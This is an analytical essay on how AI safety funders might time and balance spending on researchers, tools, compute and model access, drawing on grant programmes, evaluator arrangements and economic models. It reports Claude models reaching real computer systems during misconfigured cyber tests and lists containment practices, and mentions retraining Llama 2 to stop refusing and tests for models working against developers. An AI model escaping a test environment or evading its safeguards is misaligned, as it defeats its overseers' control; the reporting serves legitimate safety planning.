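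For researchers to plan around a promise of compute, it would need to specify the type of chip, the hours available each quarter and who can enforce the agreement. A laboratory that promises safety research a percentage of its compute without a timetable commits itself to very little, whatever share it ought to give at each date.

### Compute for researchers outside the companies

Several programmes give compute to outside researchers, usually along with something else. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes free use of 256 A100 GPUs, with a dedicated support team. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that combines grants with compute from Amazon's cloud business. The fund began with £15 million in July 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that by February 2026 it had £27 million and was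 backing some 60 projects, which works out at about £450,000 each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a fellowship that OpenAI runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models.

| Programme | Money | Compute | Help from people | Model access |
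|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | None | Time on shared GPUs | Technical support | None beyond what users already have |
| Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud computing | Mentoring by the institute's scientists | None listed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend | Credits for querying models | Mentoring by OpenAI staff, and fellow researchers | Queries, but no internal systems |
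| Thinking Machines grants | None | Up to $50,000 in credits | None listed | Retraining of open-weight models |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough compute can inspect or retrain it. None of the four programmes gives access to the internals of a closed model. The Alignment Project comes closest to what an academic group needs, because it pays for staff as well as compute. The Thinking Machines credits suit a group that already has staff and wants, for example, to test whether safeguards still work after retraining.

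The Center for AI Safety clearly has to ration its cluster, although figures on waiting lists and use are hard to find. It restricted new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. An older form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed and said the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. The center's *New Project Approval Form* sets out further limits for those who get in. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. These rules favour many small experiments over a few large ones. If 20 groups shared the cluster equally, each would have about 13 GPUs.

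Universities have few machines of their own. Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* lists 40 H100 GPUs, a newer type, for everyone affiliated with the university's institute for human-centred AI. Researchers have to request access through a faculty member.

Some useful safety research is very cheap, though. The Center for AI Safety's cluster supported a study showing that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. The cluster also supported a team that built a lie detector that simply asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. For projects like these, a good idea and an available model matter more than a large budget. But the center chose these examples to show what its cluster could do, and they involve models now several generations old. Training automated researchers,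 or studying how a fault changes with a model's size, would cost far more.

### Buying rented compute last

The obvious objection to securing compute first is that a funder can rent it within days, once the researchers and tools are ready. Waiting also avoids buying chips that become outdated before the work begins. Anyone who bought A100s for a project that started after the H100 came out could have bought newer chips by waiting. Cash set aside for compute keeps more of its value than hardware does, and it can be spent on something else if the project changes.

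Compute grants take longer to arrive. The Alignment Project opened its first round of applications on 30 July 2025 and planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November, 14 to 16 weeks later. Applications for the OpenAI fellowship closed on 3 May 2026 for a start on 14 September. A group that relies on compute grants should apply about half a year before it needs the compute and have a backup plan in case it is turned down.

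In all the shortages described so far, researchers were asking for free use of chips, OpenAI's safety team from its own employer and the academics from a charity. These cases don't show that a safety group with money would be unable to rent GPUs, and there seem to be no public figures on how often that happens. General reports of chip shortages would not settle the question either, because a company that wants tens of thousands of connected chips for a year faces a very different market from a team that wants eight for a weekend.

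The risk is greater for medium-sized projects that need many connected GPUs at once. A team can reduce it by reserving capacity, which means committing in advance to pay for certain chips in certain months. Suppose a team costs $120,000 a month and will need 64 GPUs for two months. If it has a 20% chance of waiting three months for them, the expected cost of idle staff is $72,000 ($0.2 \times 3 \times 120{,}000$). A reservation is worth up to that much extra, provided that the team is ready on time. If the team misses its slot, it pays $184,000 for about 92,000 unused GPU-hours, at $2 an hour. (These prices and probabilities are invented.) Research projects are often late, so this possible loss reduces the value of a reservation.

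I think the objection is mostly right about compute. A funder should budget for compute from the start, since otherwise a new researcher may arrive with nothing to work on. But the funder can usually wait until late to buy it, and reserve capacity only for large runs with a firm date.

### What a developer can permit

The same reasoning doesn't apply to model access, which nobody can rent at short notice. The table shows what each kind of access would add to the hypothetical study of whether a model deceives its users.

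| Kind of access | What it adds to the study | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | Comparing what the model reports with what it did | The developer, usually to any customer |
| Retraining | Training the model to report falsely, then checking whether a test notices | The developer, or nobody if the weights are public |
| Weights and internal workings | Looking for signs that the model had the true answer available | The developer, or nobody if the weights are public |
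| An unreleased model, or one with reduced safeguards | Finding problems before release, or seeing what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | The developer, to selected testers |
| Full written reasoning | Reading what the model wrote to itself before a false report | The developer, to selected testers |
| Records and staff | Learning whether training rewarded false reports, and whether users have already met them | The developer, to very few people |

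Open-weight models make the second and third kinds available to everyone. These models are good enough for some questions, but findings about an open-weight model may not hold for the closed model that a company is about to release.

The evaluator METR has obtained most of these kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence matters because testing a finished model can't show how it was trained.

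METR got roughly the access of an Anthropic employee in October 2026, about a year after it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, and it had already been testing Anthropic's models before that review. METR's *Featured Research* lists the review in October 2025, three more projects on Anthropic's risks and monitoring between March and May 2026, and an investigation of an OpenAI incident in August. A group that nobody at the company knows should probably expect to wait longer, and money would not shorten the wait much.

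### The pause in outside cyber evaluations

In the summer of 2026, outside groups that tested Anthropic's unreleased models for hacking ability lost that access for several weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during such tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a third party's test environment was misconfigured, which left the models connected to the internet although their instructions said they were not. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, its own. It also paused some higher-risk training, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). By 31 August, the outside tests had resumed, Reuters reported.

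During the pause, an evaluator with excellent staff, finished test software and plenty of compute would still have been unable to test these models. The tests also need versions with reduced safeguards, because a model's hacking ability can't be measured if it refuses to hack. Only Anthropic could supply these versions. Commercial customers were no better protected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes how Anthropic suspended its latest models in the same month that it opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations.

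Access was plainly what these evaluators lacked, but they lost it because a tool was faulty. Restoring it took better tools and more staff time. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run the tests in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision.
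- Confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for other ways in.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not touch.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

A small group without an infrastructure engineer would struggle to do all of this. The pause also shows that one group's mistake can make other groups lose access. A sealed test environment shared by many evaluators would therefore benefit all of them, and a funder who wants to protect access might do well to pay for one.

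### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the pledge left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House document at the end of the month that included a voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

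Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights but less access. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

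In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged, because each evaluator sees only what its own assessment requires. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if the models did so. OpenAI will supply the compute for their tests. Access agreements can therefore include compute, but funding compute alone does not give evaluators access to a closed model.

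The companies choose their own evaluators, which is an obvious weakness of these arrangements. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, the access these arrangements promise will be less useful than it appears.

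More access also doesn't guarantee better tests. Working inside Anthropic wouldn't fix an evaluator's poor test for deception. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is hard to know whether researchers can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested.

Funders can't buy this access, but they can affect who can use it. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already have a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The non-profits discussing pilots with Anthropic would use their own funding. METR, for example, accepts no payment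 for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free model use. Without philanthropic money for salaries, more of the embedded evaluator roles would probably go to firms that the AI companies pay. This seems to me the best argument for moving quickly, and specifically for funding experienced evaluators, since they are the people a developer might agree to let in.

A group that wins access also has to be ready for it. If Apollo's team spent two of its four months at OpenAI building software, it would have only two left for evaluation, and the models would keep changing in the meantime. An evaluator should therefore start negotiating a year or more ahead, but try to have access begin once its staff and most of its tools are in place.

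## The case for holding money back, and the case against

A funder could compare tools, staff and compute and still decide to fund none of them this year. Money in an investment account grows, and it can pay for any of the three later.

Suppose a foundation has $2 million for a suite that tests whether AI agents secretly cooperate with each other. If it pays now, the engineers have to guess how the agents of 2028 will communicate. If it invests the money at 7% and waits two years, it will have $2.29 million, and the engineers can look at the agents that developers have actually built. Coding models may do most of the programming by then. If that cuts the cost of a suite to $500,000, the foundation can buy four suites and have money left over. (These figures are invented.)

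The argument for holding money back is strong when the work depends on a guess about future models and AI will soon do it cheaply. It is weak for training a researcher, which takes years whenever it starts. The argument also leaves out problems that arise during the wait. If agents start to cooperate secretly in 2027, the foundation will still have its money but won't have a test to detect the cooperation.

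### Which work should wait

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), an essay on labour rather than money, describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one date than at another.

One argument for waiting is nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

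The other four effects favour early work:

- Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner people correct it, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Making them early leaves more years in which to use them.
- Growth is work that produces more labour later, such as persuading other people to join. An early hour of this could well produce a hundred later hours, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
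- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as each floor of a skyscraper needs the floor below it. Extra workers can't replace the missing time. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the following decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Nearsightedness matters least for money, influence and committed people, since they can be redirected to whatever turns out to be important. Applied to safety inputs, his advice would put broad training before specialised tools, though he did not divide the work that way.

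He gave this advice assuming that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, because surveys at the time gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Coefficient Giving now thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years, which weakens both halves of the argument. Researchers can try a safety method on the immediate predecessors of the models they worry about, so they have to guess less. A recruitment drive that takes ten years to yield results may yield them too late.

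Some early research is also worth doing for its indirect benefits. It can show whether a risk is credible, and it gives a new field enough academic standing to attract others. A reader of the essay added that people who only talk about research mostly attract others who like talking about it. A forum editor reposted the essay in January 2026 and asked whether the past decade should have put more into growth and less into research. The few people who replied leaned towards growth, but nobody offered data.

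### Preparing for an unknown date

Waiting to understand the danger better is risky if nobody knows when it will come. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord that only people working now can prepare for an early arrival of powerful AI, while many people will have the chance to prepare for a late one. Each extra hour of work should add more if powerful AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.

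He compares an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving soon, within 20 years, with one aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the extra work, $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work will be, and $r$ is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is upside down because he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so the thousandth hour adds a tenth as much as the hundredth.

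Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as work for a later one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

The answer changes if work done now attracts more work later. In a second model, where the total effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially, the ratio is 0.66, so preparing for the later date is about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for the earlier one. He regards the two models as opposite extremes. Each ratio rests on the guesses of five to eight people, who disagreed enough that replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the result.

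A funder can prepare for more than one possible date for AI's arrival. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that direct work for an early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI comes later. It adds that postponing all the work for a late arrival has drawbacks. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that deep uncertainty about the date should shape the community's whole portfolio of work. Early spending on people fits this reasoning well because much of it keeps its value if the expected date turns out to be wrong, unlike spending on a test suite for one generation of models.

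### How fast to spend a fund

Economists usually treat a funder's saving as a choice about what share of its money to spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In its model, the funder divides its money between safety research and investments once a decade. The model assumes that nobody knows how much research is necessary, and that humanity dies out if too little has been done when AGI arrives.

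The best spending rate peaks at 3% a year if there is a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, and is 5% a year for the first decade if there is a 50% chance within ten years. These rates are low partly because leftover money still does some good after AGI. In an earlier version of the model that counted only survival, the funder spent much faster, and under some conditions spent everything at once.

In reply to a reader, the author also tried replacing money with labour in the model. If a community has 1% of the labour it needs and can grow by 20% a year through recruitment, the best plan in this version is to do nothing but recruit until 2050. This is an extreme form of funding people first, and the author was not sure the modelling was correct. The model also doesn't limit how many newcomers existing staff can supervise.

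Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrive at much higher rates with a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing risk from AGI, and each year divides it among research, influence and savings. Research means the ability to make AGI go well, given complete control over the system. Influence means the degree of control over how developers build it, whether through personal contacts or through laws. The stock of research $R$ changes according to

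$$\dot R = x^{\eta} R^{\alpha} - \delta R$$

where $x$ is yearly spending on research, $\eta$ sets how quickly returns diminish, $\alpha$ is how far existing research makes new research cheaper, and $\delta$ is the rate of decay.

Their best guess for $\eta$ is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% more research that year. This counts against saving everything for the end. Compared with one year at $10 million, two such years add twice as much research, while a single year at $20 million adds 1.23 times as much.

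In the model, research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value every 2.8 years. The research figure looks too low even if we accept the guess it was based on, that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. At 3% a year, about 43% would still be useful after those 28 years.

The two stocks combine through a CES function into "preparedness", $S$. The chance that AGI goes well is then an S-shaped function of preparedness:

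$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l(S - S_0)}}$$

The odds of success are even at $S_0$, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is there. Far below $S_0$, extra preparation barely helps, and far above it the problem is already nearly solved. A funder with little money therefore does best to save until it can reach the steep part, while a rich one should spend immediately to reach it. In the standard case, starting with ten times as much money roughly doubles the value of the best plan.

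The table shows the best average share of the funder's capital to spend each year on research and influence combined, between 2022 and 2030. A range means that Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for the same case.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
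| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual spending at the time was between 1% and 3%. In the table, a hard problem favors spending early if AGI is near, because savings have no time to grow, and saving first if AGI is far off, because the funder starts on the flat part of the curve.

A funder loses less from imperfect timing than these rates suggest. In most cases, the best plan is only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone. Cook and Corlouer also test the effect of a clear warning before AGI arrives. A year's notice, in which the funder can spend a fifth of the money, raises the plan's value by 56%. This is a reason to keep a reserve, but the prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

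The most relevant result for complementary inputs is that the funder's best spending plan depends on how well research and influence can replace each other. Under the chosen parameter values, the community already has much more research than influence, after weighting each by importance. If the two replace each other very poorly, the funder has to spend quickly to build up influence. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper. So a shortage of a complement can be a reason to spend sooner, as well as to choose that complement.

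When influence decays fast or soon becomes expensive, poor substitution also strengthens the case for preparing for an early date, presumably because influence bought in 2022 would be mostly gone by 2050 and too costly to replace.

The funding inputs are badly out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AGI safety, from an estimated $32.3 billion held by effective altruist donors. Over half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the estimate. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The solver also doesn't always find the best plan. The range of 5% to 35% is useful mainly as a sign that short timelines and scarce complements favour faster spending, and a foundation shouldn't adopt it as a target for 2027.

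### Timing safety research during a takeoff

Two working papers from November 2026 cover a much shorter period, the months in which AI speeds up its own development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, the period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and, if development runs at full speed, ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the same technology to examine whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay.

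Safety knowledge $S$ grows according to

$$\dot S = \sigma(F)\,y(s) - d\,\dot F\,S$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model, running from 0 to 1 over the period, and $s$ is the share of compute in safety research. The term $\sigma(F)$ is how much a month of research adds at the usual share, and $y(s)$ is how much a different share speeds it up. The last term represents fading. As capability advances, knowledge gained on weaker models loses value at the rate $d$, which is zero in the standard case.

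The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Knowledge, S, multiplies the catastrophe's monthly hazard, roughly its chance of happening that month, by $e^{-S}$. Halving the hazard takes about eight months with the usual 5% of compute and 2.9 months with all of it, so twenty times the compute makes learning less than three times as fast. This is partly because half the usual learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute.

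The timing of spending matters because some safety work has to be done in sequence. In the second paper's scenario, the final model's risk must be halved 5.8 times to stay under a monthly cap, which takes at least 17.2 months even if every chip works on safety. A company that started in the scenario's last three months couldn't catch up, however much it spent.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, the company should make the ratio of safety compute to customer compute higher at the beginning than later. Gan argues that knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger, and that customers lose less early on because a given share of compute does less for them while chips are fewer and models weaker. The only opposing consideration is the ordinary preference for having services sooner, which is weak at 3% a year.

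The estimates of the effect's size come from a scenario in which customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 58% if a constant 14.8% of compute goes to safety. It falls to 51% under a plan that starts with over a third of compute in safety and drops to 5% halfway up the capability scale, with customers giving up the same total amount of services. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

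These percentages follow from a set of assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The productivity of safety research comes from the same group's judgment that a stricter regime would cut the risk to 40%, which both papers treat as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. That is a modelling choice, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces such a hazard.

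The model also leaves out one ordinary reason to wait, which is that safety research may benefit from having more compute. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a 5% share in month 12 contains four times as much compute as at the start, but it adds the same amount of knowledge. If the extra compute did help, the growth of compute could stop favouring early work, though early knowledge would still protect more of what follows.

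The second paper directly considers whether a company should wait before pausing capability research. The company pauses once, for 12 months, and gives the freed compute to safety before resuming its earlier path. A later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives afterwards outweighs the protection lost before it, plus any added danger from pausing with a stronger model in use. The table shows when that happens.

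| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

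Waiting brings a real gain only when both stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have faded, and even then the gain is about three points. Waiting too long is worse, because by roughly the last two months of the full-speed path, the current model is so dangerous that pausing further would add risk under standard assumptions.

Gan derived this condition for a company's compute, but a funder could also use it to sort options. General-purpose scaffolding, which soon goes out of date, probably meets both parts of the condition, while records of research in progress meet neither. A researcher's judgement seems closer to the records.

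### Spending in 2026 or in 2028

The current debate is mostly about the next two or three years. *We need unhobbled donors* claims that a dollar in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because American politicians are settling their positions on AI before the midterm elections and programmes that recruit young people are still taking shape. The claim about politics is plausible for campaigns and policy work, but it has little bearing on when to pay for a grader or rent a GPU.

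Cheaper AI labour has led to opposite recommendations. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders have been far too conservative and should aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years. Ordinary salaries and grants can't absorb that much, so it proposes buying automated research labour. The upper figure is around fifty times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to exceed in 2026, and the wide range shows how rough the target is.

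*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly making research cheap to carry out, but that within the next 18 months it won't replace the judgement needed to choose and formulate questions. Africa would stop funding the capacity to implement ideas, and expects the returns to experienced researchers with good judgement to rise sharply. This is a case for delaying spending on programmers and routine experiments, but not on the senior people who are already scarce.

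Both sides expect AI to do the routine work, so they disagree less than they appear to. They differ on whether money can usefully buy large amounts of that work yet, which depends on whether anyone can check the results.

An expected wave of donations is another reason to spend now, at least for a small donor. Suppose the field spends $1 billion this year and $4 billion in 2028, and returns diminish as fast as Cook and Corlouer assume for research. An extra dollar this year then adds 2.6 times as much research as an extra dollar in 2028. Investing that dollar at 7% for two years would turn it into only $1.14, which is too little to make up the difference. The argument fails if grantmakers and supervisors are already too busy to put an extra dollar to good use this year.

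Whether to fund a single project now or later depends on how likely people are to need it before the later version would be ready. The foundation with $2 million could buy one test suite now or the equivalent of 4.6 suites in two years. With the same diminishing returns, 4.6 suites are worth about 1.6 times as much as one. If the early suite would keep its full value, buying now is better when the chance of needing it within two years is above 37%. If it would lose half its value by then, that threshold rises to 52%. A funder should therefore wait if it thinks such a need is unlikely before 2028, but buy now if it expects agents to become dangerous next year.

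### Why these models can't rank tools, staff and compute

None of this work can settle which of the three inputs to fund first. Cook and Corlouer's model combines technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models into one research stock, with one price and one rate of decay, so a grant that trains a supervisor has the same effect as a grant that pays for a scaffold if they cost the same. In the simpler savings model, money becomes research instantly. Ord separates kinds of labour but does not describe how much one kind needs another.

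In Gan's papers, compute is the only safety input the company chooses. The people and software that turn compute into knowledge enter the model only through $\sigma(F)$, which the company can't change by hiring or building anything. The best plan in Gan's scenario raises safety's share of compute from 5% to more than a third on the first day, but a safety team with the staff and graders for 5% could not use seven times as much compute overnight.

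If compute is a poor substitute for people, someone would have to hire the staff and write the software months before the plan begins, and even earlier if the compute is front-loaded. If automated researchers can use the extra chips with little supervision, most of that preparation becomes unnecessary, and a funder could save the money for compute.

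## How far one input can replace another

It would matter little which input a funder paid for first if a safety team could make up for missing compute by designing better experiments, or for missing researchers by running more experiments. If the team could do neither, any input that arrived early would go unused until the rest came.

The closest thing to a measurement is Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour and compute replace each other in AI companies' research. One method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means replacement is easy, and another gave −0.10, which means there is roughly none.

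### Two estimates from four companies

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. Companies publish few of the necessary figures. The headcounts come from a business database and include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Pay comes from company accounts for some years, and from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. The price of compute is the rental price of the GPUs each company probably used, adjusted for their speed.

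The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu estimated how much compute each company used to train its models, then assumed that research used a third as much. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

Their baseline method looks at how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute:

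$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $H$ is headcount, $w$ is pay, $r$ is the price of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and compute per employee grew by an even larger proportion, so the estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58.

The other method counts experiments instead of raw compute. Some ideas have to be tested at close to the size of the company's largest model, the frontier model. If research compute and the frontier model both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these tests than before. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by training compute, and the estimate falls to −0.10.

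In an invented example, the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company's compute per employee rises a hundredfold. A hundredfold is tenfold twice over, so the elasticity is 2. Over the same years, the compute needed for the frontier model rises a thousandfold. A frontier-sized experiment now costs a hundred times as much relative to pay, and the company can run a tenth as many per employee. The quantity fell tenfold while the price rose tenfold twice over, so the elasticity is 0.5.

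A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, because a company minimising its costs would not buy relatively more of an input when its price rises. But the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Whitfill and Wu read it as a sign that experiments and labour are close to perfect complements. Adding twice the larger of their two standard errors, 0.42, to the estimate gives about 0.7, which is still below one.

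The assumption that research always gets a third as much compute as training is most damaging here, because it means a company can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year and only its headcount can change. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research differently. The error would distort both elasticities if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

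The estimates also vary with the data and the calculation:

| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

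Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the right-hand column. But in the left-hand column, pricing compute a different way brings the elasticity below one, so the case for easy replacement is weaker than an elasticity of 2.58 would suggest.

They don't choose between the methods. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. They also caution that the sample is small, that the model treats all labour as equally skilled, and that something else may have raised both pay and compute per employee. They assume AI did no research work before 2025, so the data can't show how well compute replaces people by running automated researchers.

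All of this concerns AI companies, whose researchers mostly try to make models more powerful. Safety research could have a higher or a lower elasticity. Some of it can be done on small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, methods developed on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so those experiments did not need frontier-sized models. But to find out whether a particular frontier model is scheming, a team has to test that model.

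### The cost of a late input

Suppose a team has all the researchers it needs, but only a tenth of its compute because the rest is late. The table shows its output as a share of what it would produce with all its compute, calculated with the CES formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with a tenth of the compute | Output with no compute |
|---|---|---|
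| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.89 | 29% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 0% |
| 2.58 | 46% | 32% |

Even at 2.58, the team loses more than half of its output while it waits. The order of funding therefore still matters when inputs are easy to replace, though it matters less.

The table also shows that for a grant that is six months late, elasticities of 0.89 and 1 are practically the same, so a funder needn't care much whether the value is just above or just below one. The difference matters more in Whitfill and Wu's model, where it largely determines whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more compute, because any value below one eventually creates a bottleneck.

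### People, compute and data as bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates from the four companies inconclusive, and treat each possible bottleneck as an open question. Human labour could slow AI research if AI agents can do only some parts of it, for example because they lack taste in choosing problems. In that case, running more agents would add less and less. Compute for experiments could slow research even if the agents were excellent, because they would still have to wait for results. A shortage of data would instead limit how capable a model becomes with a given algorithm and amount of compute, though there is evidence that better algorithms work mainly by letting models learn more from existing data.

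These possibilities call for different purchases, so knowing only that "AI research has bottlenecks" tells a funder little about what to buy. Cunningham and colleagues also show why progress on one part of the work can be misleading. Suppose a method has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and making that step even cheaper saves almost nothing more. They call this a "growth spurt", meaning fast progress that stalls unless AI starts to help with the other step too. A safety team that automates its experiments but still reads every transcript by hand could speed up and then stall in the same way.

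Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a long list of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. As in Kremer's O-ring model, quantity can't fully replace quality, because running more copies of an AI model doesn't help with a task it can't do. The tasks are complements, so the ones that AI can't do limit the total. With unlimited AI labour, research output can reach at most

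$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

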